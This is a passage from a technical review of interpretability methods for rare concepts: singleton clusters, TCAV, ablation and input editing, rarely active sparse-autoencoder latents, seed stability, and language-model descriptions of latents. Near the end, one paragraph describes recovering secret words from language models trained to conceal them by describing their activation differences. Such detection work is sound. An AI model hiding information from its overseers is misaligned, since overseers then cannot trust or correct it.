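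Repeating the test with new random examples does not solve this, because the concept examples stay the same. Suppose the network ignores the concept, the slope is the same for every image in the class, and each run uses the same single concept example and 30 new random images. Chance features of the concept example would then give most runs the same sign. The average over 500 runs would differ significantly from 0.5 in about 98% of cases, so a concept the network ignores would usually pass. With 50 concept examples, it would still pass in about 87% of cases, so consistency across these runs is weak evidence however many concept examples are used.

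Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, with the concept examples fixed, the variance of the direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N* as the number of random examples, *N*, grows. But the direction settles on a value that depends on the chosen concept examples, so for a singleton it can be very stable and still mostly accidental. In separate experiments with images, tables and text, they varied the number of concept examples and found that more examples generally made the direction more stable. The TCAV scores improved less reliably because slopes close to zero can easily change sign.

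### Removing the direction from the activations

Removing a direction tests whether the network's output depends on it. If *m* is the average activation and *v* has length 1, the researcher replaces an activation *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − ((*a* − *m*) · *v*) *v*

and runs the rest of the network. This gives the activation an average value along *v* and leaves everything else alone. If the probability of "poisonous" falls sharply for the mushrooms in the cluster but hardly changes for other mushrooms, the network may be using what the cluster has in common.

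This test fails on a singleton's own image. The fitted direction runs from the average activation to that image's activation, so removing it returns exactly *m*. This removes everything specific to the image, including the mushroom's colour and shape and the cloth beneath it. The output will probably change, but it would do so for any unusual photograph.

Removing the direction from the same image used to fit it is too destructive. With two examples, the researcher can instead fit the direction to one and remove it from the other, but this test is too weak. In the 500-unit example, it would on average remove about 5% of the concept's shift from the second image, so the output might barely change even if the network relies on the concept.

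More examples reduce these problems, but two others remain. Removing a direction can create activations unlike any in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. The network may also recognise the same mushroom in several ways. If it uses both the ring and the cap, removing the ring's direction may have no effect because the cap is enough.

### Editing the input

Editing the input does not require fitting a direction. A researcher can paste the green cloth from one mushroom photograph into 200 others and measure how the probability of "poisonous" changes. A single cloth from the cluster then yields 200 measurements, which is a major advantage when a pattern has only one known example. The M score of Hartley and colleagues works in the same way.

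However, editing requires a guess about what the pattern is. If the researcher edits the ring but the network uses the cloth, the result will be negative even though the cluster represents something the network uses. Testing the ring and cloth separately and then together would show whether the network needs both. The edit also has to be accurate. When Hartley and colleagues removed a single pixel from their letter "A", the network's response changed significantly, so a roughly redrawn ring might not produce the same response as the original.

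A ring pasted from one photograph also keeps that photograph's lighting and blur, and its edges may look unnatural. Pasting this ring into 200 pictures will therefore give a precise estimate of this patch's effect, but only weak evidence about rings in general. The researcher would learn more from using a ring from a second photograph than from pasting the first into another 200 pictures.

Editing images can work well for testing common concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 images from 100 classes and removed the concepts with the highest importance scores, then compared this with removing concepts in random order. Removing the top five caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. In another test, they placed pieces of the four most important concepts at random on blank images. For 20 classes, the network still gave the right label more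 than 80% of the time. But a rare concept barely affects average accuracy, so the researcher needs to measure the effect on the photographs in the cluster or on new ones containing the pattern.

Kim and colleagues used editing to check TCAV itself. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see whether each network relied on the picture or the text, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. This is good evidence that TCAV can work, but the picture concepts used images from entire classes, so it provides little evidence about a direction fitted to three examples.

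### Comparing with equally few random examples

All these tests need a comparison that shares their weaknesses. Yeh and colleagues describe a concept as related to a class if its TCAV score differs significantly from the scores of random concepts, whose "examples" are random inputs. For a small cluster, the random concepts must also be small:

1. Choose many random groups with the same number of independent examples as the cluster.
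2. Fit a direction to each group in exactly the same way, using the same layer and the same number of random images for contrast.
3. Apply the same intervention along each direction and record the change in output.
4. See how many random groups have an effect at least as large as the cluster's.

Group size matters because a direction fitted to fewer examples contains more accidental variation. In the 500-unit example, the difference between the averages would have a length of about 22 for one random image but only about 3 for a group of 50. Adding the longer difference to an activation would disturb it far more, so comparing a single image with groups of 50 could make an ordinary image look important.

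The comparison should also match the search, as with a null model for a cluster's tightness, so the random groups should be about as unusual as the cluster. For a singleton, the removal test erases everything distinctive about the image when it removes the image's own direction, but may change very little when it removes another image's direction. A fair comparison therefore removes each random image's own direction from that image. Every activation then becomes the average, so the test cannot distinguish a learned concept from any other unusual image.

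For TCAV, comparing average slopes is better than comparing scores. In the simplified example with the same slope throughout the class, about half of the random singletons would score close to 1, so a score of 1 would be very weak evidence that the network uses the concept. If the network uses the concept as strongly as assumed above, a singleton's slope would on average be one standard deviation above those of random images, which is too small a difference to detect. A negative result for a singleton is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the pattern. The difference would be about 1.7 standard deviations for a group of three and 3.2 for a group of ten.

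To check a result from an edited image, the researcher can paste in patches of the same size from randomly chosen photographs. If most patches of bright cloth raise the probability of "poisonous" as much as the green cloth does, the network is probably responding to the brightness or to the editing. If the green cloth has a much larger effect than nearly all the other patches, the network probably uses something about that cloth, even if only one photograph in the cluster shows it.

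## Rarely active features in sparse autoencoders

In a sparse autoencoder, the counterpart of a singleton cluster is a latent active on exactly one token in the sample. Such a latent is in one way easier to judge than a k-means singleton. The autoencoder may have learned its direction from a training set thousands of times larger than the sample, so a researcher doesn't have to fit a direction to one example. But training can also produce latents that fire occasionally and represent nothing.

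### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Each token gives a list *x* of 512 activations. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

*f<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *w<sub>i</sub>* · (*x* − *b*) + *c<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern that latent *i* detects, *c<sub>i</sub>* sets its threshold, and *b* is an offset that all the latents share. The latent fires if *f<sub>i</sub>* is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions *d<sub>i</sub>* of the latents that fired:

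*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* *d<sub>i</sub>*

Training minimises the average, over all tokens, of

|*x* − *x̂*|<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases the loss when latents are active, so most latents stay off for most tokens. A newer design, TopK, removes the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active latents for each token, where *k* is often 64.

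The loss offers little reward for learning a rare pattern. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share *p* of tokens and adds a vector of length *m* to the activations, and no existing latent helps to represent it. Ignoring it costs *m*<sup>2</sup> each time it occurs. With a latent for it, the best activation is *m* − λ/2, and the average saving per token is

*p*(*m* − λ/2)<sup>2</sup>

With λ = 2, a pattern of length 3 saves 4 units per occurrence. If one such pattern occurs in one token in 1,000 and another in one in 10 million, the rarer one would need a length of 201 to save as much on average. The dictionary has a limited number of latents, so training tends to use them for common patterns, much as k-means tends to place its centres in large groups.

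### Firing frequency and the size of the sample

The expected number of tokens on which a latent fires is its firing frequency multiplied by the number of tokens examined. As with cluster size, the average firing frequency depends on the settings, here the number of latents in the dictionary and the number active on each token. If 64 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average frequency is 64/16,384, or 0.39%. With 131,072 latents and the same 64 active, the average is 0.05%, so a latent that fires on 0.05% of tokens is average in this dictionary but rare in the smaller one.

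The count also depends on how strongly a latent must activate to count as firing. Bricken and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, and 81% of the tokens on which it fires are Arabic. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. A stricter threshold would lower this latent's frequency and raise the share of Arabic among the tokens on which it fires.

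A sample can easily contain no activations of a rare latent. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens is expected to fire 0.1 times in a sample of one million. By the Poisson formula, the chance that it fires at least once is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 10%.

| Firing frequency | Chance of firing at all in 1 million tokens | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of one example | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of ten |
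| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 30,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million | 16 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million | 157 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million | 1.6 billion |

These figures assume that firings are independent, which is optimistic for text. A latent that responds to a rare surname may fire ten times in one article and nowhere else. At the same average frequency of one in ten million, a million-token sample of whole articles has only about a 1% chance of containing such an article. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem in the examples they displayed by sampling 100 million tokens but only ten from each passage.

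The autoencoders were trained on about eight billion tokens. A latent that fires on one in ten million tokens would fire about 800 times in that data, but usually not at all in a sample of one million tokens.

### The very low frequency group of 2023

When Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing frequencies of their latents on a logarithmic scale, many of the plots had two peaks. In one dictionary, the peaks were near one in 100,000 and one in ten million. The researchers could make sense of almost all the latents in the more frequent group but almost none in the other. They called the less frequent group the "ultralow density cluster" and suspected that it was an artefact of training.

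Besides the lack of an interpretation, their evidence included the suspect latents' unusual thresholds and unusual relation between encoder and decoder. These properties separated them from the other latents even when the two humps overlapped. Longer training also silenced more of the suspect latents, whereas a latent that represented a rare pattern would have had more chances to learn it.

In a replication published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda found that over half of the latents in another dictionary belonged to a group of rarely active latents. Almost all of the latents in this group had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input. The same direction also appeared with other random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it was a real property of the language model.

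Anthropic, the company where Bricken and colleagues worked, later offered a different explanation. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), these latents never found a useful direction to represent:

1. When such a latent fires, it adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training pushes its activation down.
2. This removes its weights on most neurons.
3. Some neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Subtracting the offset *b* gives them a nearly constant value, so weights on them can act as an extra negative threshold.
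4. Training pushes all the failed latents towards these same weights, so their encoders end up alike.

The same direction recurred across seeds because every run used the same language model and training method. Its recurrence therefore doesn't rule out an artefact of the training method. The decoder directions were more informative than this recurrence because they were indistinguishable from random directions.

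When Nanda trained an autoencoder whose latents could not use the shared direction, another group of very low frequency latents formed around a new direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, ran a similar test on suspicious latents at the other extreme, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. After they removed these latents' directions from the activations, a new autoencoder learned almost no very frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents did not have this effect. The very frequent latents thus depended on something particular in the language model, whereas the failed low-frequency latents formed again without their original direction.

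### How later training methods treat inactive latents

Bricken and colleagues had already tried to revive latents that stopped firing. At four points in training, they identified latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million tokens, and gave each one the direction of a single input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. A latent reset this way therefore starts out much like a singleton cluster, and further training determines whether it also fires on other inputs.

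Anthropic also tried "ghost grads", which give silent latents an extra training signal. These helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. TopK autoencoders remove the L1 penalty that Anthropic blamed for the failed latents, but a latent can still stay silent if it never reaches the top *k*. Researchers therefore often add an auxiliary loss, which trains silent latents to reconstruct what the active ones fail to reconstruct.

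Methods for reviving dead latents can reduce waste, but they may also disturb rare latents that work properly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) treat a latent as dead if it has been inactive for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. A working latent that activates on one in a million tokens has about an 85% chance of being inactive for that long. The auxiliary loss could then pull it towards a more common pattern. Bricken and colleagues waited 625 times as long, so they would rarely mistake such a latent for a dead one.

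### Dead, almost dead and rare latents

A dead latent never fires, but a researcher can only observe that it did not fire in a particular sample. In one of Bricken and colleagues' main dictionaries, 168 of the 4,096 latents did not fire in 100 million tokens. With 95% confidence, any one of these latents fires less than about three times per 100 million tokens. At that upper limit, it would fire about 240 times in the eight billion training tokens.

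The word "dead" is much less informative when the sample is smaller. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports the share of latents that never fire in 5,000 held-out tokens. A latent that fires on one in 5,000 tokens on average would be counted as dead 37% of the time, and one that fires on one in 100,000 would be counted as dead 95% of the time.

An almost dead latent fires occasionally but represents nothing, like those in the very low frequency group. Bricken and colleagues found 292 latents in the same dictionary that fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other atypical properties. They excluded these and the dead latents from their main analyses. Nanda set the cut-off for the low-frequency group at one token in 10,000. That cut-off would exclude the latents that fired on about one token in 100,000, almost all of which Bricken and colleagues found interpretable,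 so a cut-off from one dictionary can be badly wrong for another.

A rare but meaningful latent should fire on tokens that have something in common, and its encoder should differ from those of the failed latents. Removing it should also change the model's predictions where it fires. Bricken and colleagues tested this by subtracting *f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>* from the activations and measuring the change for each token. This removes only the part of the activations that the autoencoder assigned to the latent, unlike removing the direction fitted to a singleton cluster. However, *d<sub>i</sub>* may still be inaccurate if the latent had few training examples.

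It can take some work to find what the tokens that activate a latent have in common. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but the third had no obvious pattern. The researchers eventually noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. Someone who only glanced at the examples might have dismissed it as a fragment of the original latent.

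### Which latents come back with a different seed

Several studies have trained autoencoders on the same activations with different starting weights and compared the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

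Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents from Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the overlap was 30%. They also trained nine dictionaries on Pythia 160M, and on average about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

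The latents that fired least often had no match in any other run, and those that fired most often had a match in all of them. But many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical shared one, and outside the extremes, frequency seemed to fall as similarity to latents in other runs rose. Firing frequency is therefore a poor substitute for training a second autoencoder to check which latents recur.

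A latent with no match in the other dictionary can still have a clear meaning. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it fired. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because it was clear in one dictionary and missing from the other, so it shows that such latents exist but not how common they are.

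Gerasimov and colleagues measured reappearance more precisely by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. This is a demanding standard, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional layer would have a cosine of only about 0.14. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. The table shows how the results for this layer varied with the type of autoencoder. (JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.)

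| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

A latent that fails to reappear would be highly unusual in the first type but fairly ordinary in the last. More training does not remove the problem. With TopK and 64 active latents, the share of latents that almost never reappeared fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

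In that setup, the unstable latents (those found in at most 5% of runs) fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. This supports a link between rarity and instability. However, 0.18% is 18,000 times the frequency at the centre of the lower hump that Bricken and colleagues found, so the result provides little evidence about latents that fire only a few times in a large sample.

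Removing unstable latents also damaged the language model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. At the average frequencies, four unstable latents fire more often in total than one stable latent, so their effect per firing must also be smaller. This is good evidence that unstable latents as a group affect predictions less, but it doesn't show how much any particular one does.

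### Why a real pattern may fail to reappear

An autoencoder can find the same structure in every run but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each example combined eight features. Latents for the first 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter, because a plane can be split into directions in many ways. If the researchers drew the eight features with equal chance, the 20 were no rarer than the rest. The unstable GPT-2 latents also occupied similar regions in different runs, although this doesn't prove that they all arose this way.

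Features that strongly affect a model can be unstable for a similar reason. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which a few very large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Each autoencoder run reconstructed this direction from a different set of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. When they handled the dominant direction separately, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

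Reappearance across runs is also limited evidence for a latent. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same data in the same order for every run, as did Paulo and Belrose, so a phrase that one document repeats many times could produce the same latent in every run, with a support of one document.

### Rare motifs in a protein network

The strongest case against treating rare latents as false comes from Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein shapes. The network has a list of activations for each position in a protein's chain of amino acids. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) examined autoencoders with 2,048 latents and counted a latent as firing when it reached 60% of its maximum.

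They first compared stable and unstable latents of equal frequency. This matching left both groups in a high-frequency band, where almost no latents were clearly interpretable. They therefore sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, of which 141 passed a basic screening. For each of these, they showed a language model four protein segments on which the latent fired and one intruder, and asked it to pick the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The pass mark was 50%, and 17 of the 141 latents (12%) reached it.

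Most latents in the less frequent band therefore failed as well. Passing was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids passed 16 of the same 17. Jedryszek and Crook got stronger evidence by checking descriptions of the latents against a protein database. One latent responded to a three-amino-acid motif known as HRD, which occurs 23 times in their collection of 196,175 positions. It detected nine of the 23, and in the proteins containing the motif it fired nowhere else. In a tenth of the collection, it would have detected about one occurrence on average, which a researcher might have attributed to chance.

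This latent and four others that respond to zinc-binding sites in proteins scored between 0.21 and 0.41 for stability across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook used a cut-off of 0.5, so a stability filter would have removed all five. They looked for a shared region that different runs might have divided differently, as in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, and found no evidence of one, but five latents are too few to rule this out. The database confirms what the latents respond to, but showing that Boltz-1 uses them would require changing the activations.

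Jedryszek and Crook also measured how useful stability was at different frequencies. They scored 12,204 latents from 21 layers on how well each matched a known biological category. Choosing only stable latents raised the share that matched by a factor of 1.88 below the 20th percentile of frequency, 1.97 between the 20th and 60th, and less than 1.1 above the 60th. Stability was informative about the rarer latents on average, even though it missed the rare motifs.

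### Testing latents against a label

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method to look for latents in a small language model that help predict whether a film review is positive. For each latent, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the reviews' labels, and gave both to a classifier. If the classifier relied much more on the latent than on the knockoff, the latent probably carried information about the label.

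With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 of 512 latents. The third and eighth strongest predictors fired on only 5.2% and 6.5% of reviews, while most of the other top ten fired on more than half. A filter that kept only the most frequently active latents could therefore have removed both.

But the 512 latents were those with the highest average activation out of 32,768, so the study doesn't show how the rarest ones behave. Even 5.2% of the 4,096 reviews is about 213 examples. A latent that fired on three reviews would probably not have been selected, and testing it would have revealed little, because three reviews can easily share a label by chance. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this selection may miss rare but important features.

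The study describes the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A latent for directors' names might be real but have no bearing on whether a review is positive.

### How far down the evidence goes

Frequent latents are sometimes no clearer than rare ones. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared latents from more than 600 autoencoders by their average share of the total activation. Given only a description of a latent, a language model ranked three examples by how strongly the latent responded to them. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and missing in some designs, but it remained when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies.

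They also point out that some tests can't detect a bad description of a rare latent. If a latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 100 tokens will contain no firing about 99% of the time, and any description that predicts "inactive" for all of them will then get a perfect score. Zhang and Wang avoid this by choosing examples at low, medium and high activation for each latent.

Other recent evaluations stop well above the rarest latents:

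- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The base frequency of the rarest is one in 2,000.
- *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses firing frequency as its baseline for predicting which latents reappear. It leaves out latents with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, which is a frequency of about one in 13,000.
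- *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) includes a dictionary of two million latents, but samples nearly all of its test cases from those that fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens, or one in 800,000.

These limits are sensible because averages over a handful of firings are unreliable. But they also mean that a dictionary's good overall score provides almost no evidence about a latent with only three examples.

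The last of these methods generates examples meant to activate a chosen latent, which could help where ordinary text contains too few. It works less well for rarer latents, and in one test all 64 attempts failed for about 6% of them. A generated example can show what activates the latent, but not whether that pattern occurs in real text.

Searching for suitable real text is often simpler. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues used. A latent that fires on one Arabic token in 10,000, and on nothing else, would fire about once in eight million tokens of the mixed text, but about 100 times in a million tokens of Arabic. To choose the text, the researcher needs a first guess about what the latent responds to, and a single example may suggest one. The latent's firing rate in the Arabic text would not match its rate in the original data, but the researcher would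 have enough examples to check the guess.

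## Working out what a rare concept means without labels or experts

A single example usually suggests several guesses about what a group means. Suppose a cluster contains one molecule, which has a ring, more than 40 atoms, a positive charge and a bromine atom. Any of these could be what set it apart, and nothing in the cluster shows which. Each further member rules out the properties it lacks, as in this invented case:

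| Molecule added | Ring | Over 40 atoms | Positive charge | Bromine | Shared by all members so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ring, size, charge, bromine |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ring, charge, bromine |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | Charge, bromine |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No | Charge |

A description can also combine properties, such as "charged, with a bromine atom". With combinations included, 15 descriptions fit molecule A, seven fit both A and B, three fit A, B and C, and one fits all four. Ruling out descriptions this way assumes that every member belongs in the cluster. If D is there only because k-means assigns every molecule to some cluster, it wrongly rules out bromine. The four molecules may also share a property that isn't on the list.

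Comparing members of a cluster quickly rules out uncommon incidental properties. Suppose molecule A has 20 incidental properties, each found independently in 30% of molecules. On average, six remain after comparison with a second member, 1.8 after a third and 0.5 after a fourth. A property found in 90% of molecules would be shared by four further members about two thirds of the time, but it can be ruled out by checking how many molecules outside the cluster also have it.

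A larger cluster doesn't make a concept's meaning clearer when two properties always occur together in its members. Kazhdan and colleagues made 500 red graphs, attached a square to 80% of them, and found that k-means with enough clusters separated the red graphs with squares from those without. "Red", "has a square" and "red with a square" all fit every graph in the cluster with squares, however large it is. The red graphs in other clusters are evidence against "red". But no blue graph has a square, so the data can't show whether the colour also matters.

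Kazhdan and colleagues also clustered real molecules, and one cluster contained only one molecule, an outlier. They describe it as containing mainly chlorine and hydroxyl groups, two of the seven chemical descriptions they tested. But every true description of a single molecule gets a perfect score on their measure, including ones they did not test.

It would help to also count the matching molecules outside the cluster. If 300 others contain a hydroxyl group, that group alone does not explain why this molecule was grouped separately. An exact drawing of the molecule matches only the cluster, but it does not explain the grouping either.

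### What people achieve with plenty of examples

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the image clusters from ACE on 30 people. In the first experiment, each question showed six images, one of which did not belong with the others. Participants picked out that image 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

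In the second experiment, participants compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the segments from the cluster 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of the answers.

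For one cluster, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These are different claims about the network, since a concept of heads should not cover a photograph of someone's legs. People can therefore recognise a group almost perfectly and still disagree about what it means. The participants also had four or more examples, from clusters that ACE had kept, so we should expect worse results for a cluster of two.

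Text seems to be harder. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran an intruder test on the latents of sparse autoencoders. As in the protein study by Jedryszek and Crook, each question had four genuine examples and one intruder. Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves and averaged 65% correct over 56 latents, where guessing would give 20%. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A language model's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a model can replace people when there are thousands of latents to test.

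An intruder test doesn't require anyone to put the concept into words, so it is attractive for unfamiliar concepts. But it can't work on a cluster with only one image, because people shown that image and an intruder can't tell which is which. Using five overlapping crops of the image wouldn't help, because anyone could find the intruder by recognising that the crops come from the same photograph. Even with two members and an intruder, any two of the three images may have something in common, so the intruder may be unclear.

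Even four examples are barely enough for an intruder test. Jedryszek and Crook ran 24 to 54 trials for each of their protein latents. If a latent had only four examples, every trial would use the same four and only the intruder would change. Ten examples would allow 210 different sets of four.

Another kind of test measures how much people can learn from one example. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs that strongly activate one part of an image network, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People were right 73% of the time after seeing one photograph, and 91% after seeing nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs.

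Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 46% of trials with one example and 82% with 18. One example clearly helps, but the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, which made the choice easier than telling a rare concept from a close alternative. The test also can't be used on a singleton, because the right answer has to be a second strongly activating photograph.

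### Planting a pattern and varying the example

When nobody knows the right answer, a researcher can test a method on artificial data with known patterns. In another artificial dataset, Kazhdan and colleagues added a purple node to 15% of the graphs and a square to 15%, both irrelevant to the task. K-means on the network's activations recovered both patterns, and more than 70% of the members of the matching clusters had the pattern. But each pattern appeared in 150 of the 1,000 graphs, so this result doesn't show whether k-means would recover a pattern with only one or two examples.

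A more relevant experiment would plant a pattern in 1, 3, 10 and 30 training examples, train several networks for each number, and record how often the clusters reveal it. This would show whether a method can find rare patterns and whether people can name them from so few members. It would not show what a particular cluster in real data means. Planted patterns also tend to be easy to name, because a person chose them.

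The researcher can instead vary the one real example. For molecule A, they can make versions without the ring, the charge or the bromine and check which still have activations close to the original's. If the version without bromine stays close and the version without the charge joins a large cluster, the charge describes the concept better than the bromine does. Testing whether the network uses the concept is different, because it involves measuring how the output changes.

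As with edits that test use, the researcher should remove the properties both one at a time and together, and can test only properties that somebody has thought of. Four properties give 16 combinations, which a computer can handle. But some combinations will be chemically impossible, and removing a ring also makes the molecule smaller.

Software can also generate an image by adjusting its pixels until it strongly activates part of a network. This avoids having to choose candidate images beforehand, but generated images seem to be poorer guides than photographs. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people were right 82% of the time after seeing generated images and 92% after seeing photographs. With a single reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. A generated image is therefore at best a supplement for someone who has even one real photograph.

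### How the nearest neighbours mislead

Researchers often fill out a small cluster with the closest inputs from other clusters, as Magister and colleagues did with their singletons. The added examples can suggest a theme, but it can easily be wrong. Suppose molecule A has a ring, a bromine atom and a positive charge, while its five nearest neighbours have a ring but neither of the other two features. A reader would see six molecules with rings and name the cluster "ring". But A shares the ring with the large cluster next to it, so of the three features, the ring is the worst explanation for why A is separate.

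The neighbours are more useful as a contrast. A researcher can list what the singleton has that the neighbours lack (here, the charge and the bromine). Borowski and colleagues found that adding weakly activating photographs for contrast tended to improve people's answers. Three participants said those photographs were important to their decisions.

Comparing the singleton with five neighbours still leaves accidental differences. If a property occurs in 30% of molecules and has no bearing on which ones are neighbours, all five will lack it 17% of the time. If the singleton has 20 such properties, three or four would appear to distinguish it. Comparing it with 50 neighbours would eliminate nearly all of these, but more distant neighbours also differ from it in more irrelevant ways.

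### Descriptions written by a language model

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them. They usually show the model some texts on which a latent is highly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the highly active texts have in common, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) outline in *Position*. Researchers then score the description on other texts, much as Heap and colleagues did.

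Working out what a concept means without labels or experts takes many examples. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, had a model summarise each concept from ten texts and checked the summary on 100 more. With a cluster of three, a researcher could write a description from two members and test it on the third, but would get only one yes-or-no result. If a cluster has only one member, no example is left to test the description on.

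Machine-written descriptions of latents can also be wrong when examples are plentiful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the latents that best predicted the labels in text datasets. Some had incorrect descriptions, and others had no apparent connection with the subject of their dataset. A fluent description of a rare latent should be trusted less than these, because there are fewer examples that could reveal a mistake.

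A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, can describe a single activation. One copy of a language model turns the activation into a few sentences, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training rewards sentences that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested these descriptions on attributes such as the native language of people writing English essays. Under almost every wording of the question, a language model identified the attributes more accurately from descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text itself. So the descriptions can reveal information that is hard to see in the input.

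*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a sentence can be good enough to identify an activation without explaining what that activation does. If a similar tool existed for the mushroom network, the description "a white mushroom with a ragged ring on a green cloth" might allow a very accurate reconstruction, but it wouldn't show which of those details made the input unusual.

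Describing a difference between activations may work better. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained to conceal a secret word. They described how each altered model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. The secret words were known, so the descriptions could be checked. A researcher could try describing the difference between a singleton and its neighbours in the same way, but this different use of the tool would first need its own test on planted patterns.

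### Whether a latent responds to new text like its examples

A description can fit every example of a latent and still be too broad. If a latent fires on three recipes for watermelon sorbet, "watermelon" fits all three, but the latent may ignore watermelons everywhere else. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by generating new text:

1. They collected 15 short texts on which a latent fired.
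2. They asked a language model to write ten new texts like them.
3. They measured the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of the new texts on which it fired.

The language model received the examples but no description of the latent. In early trials, adding a machine-written description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

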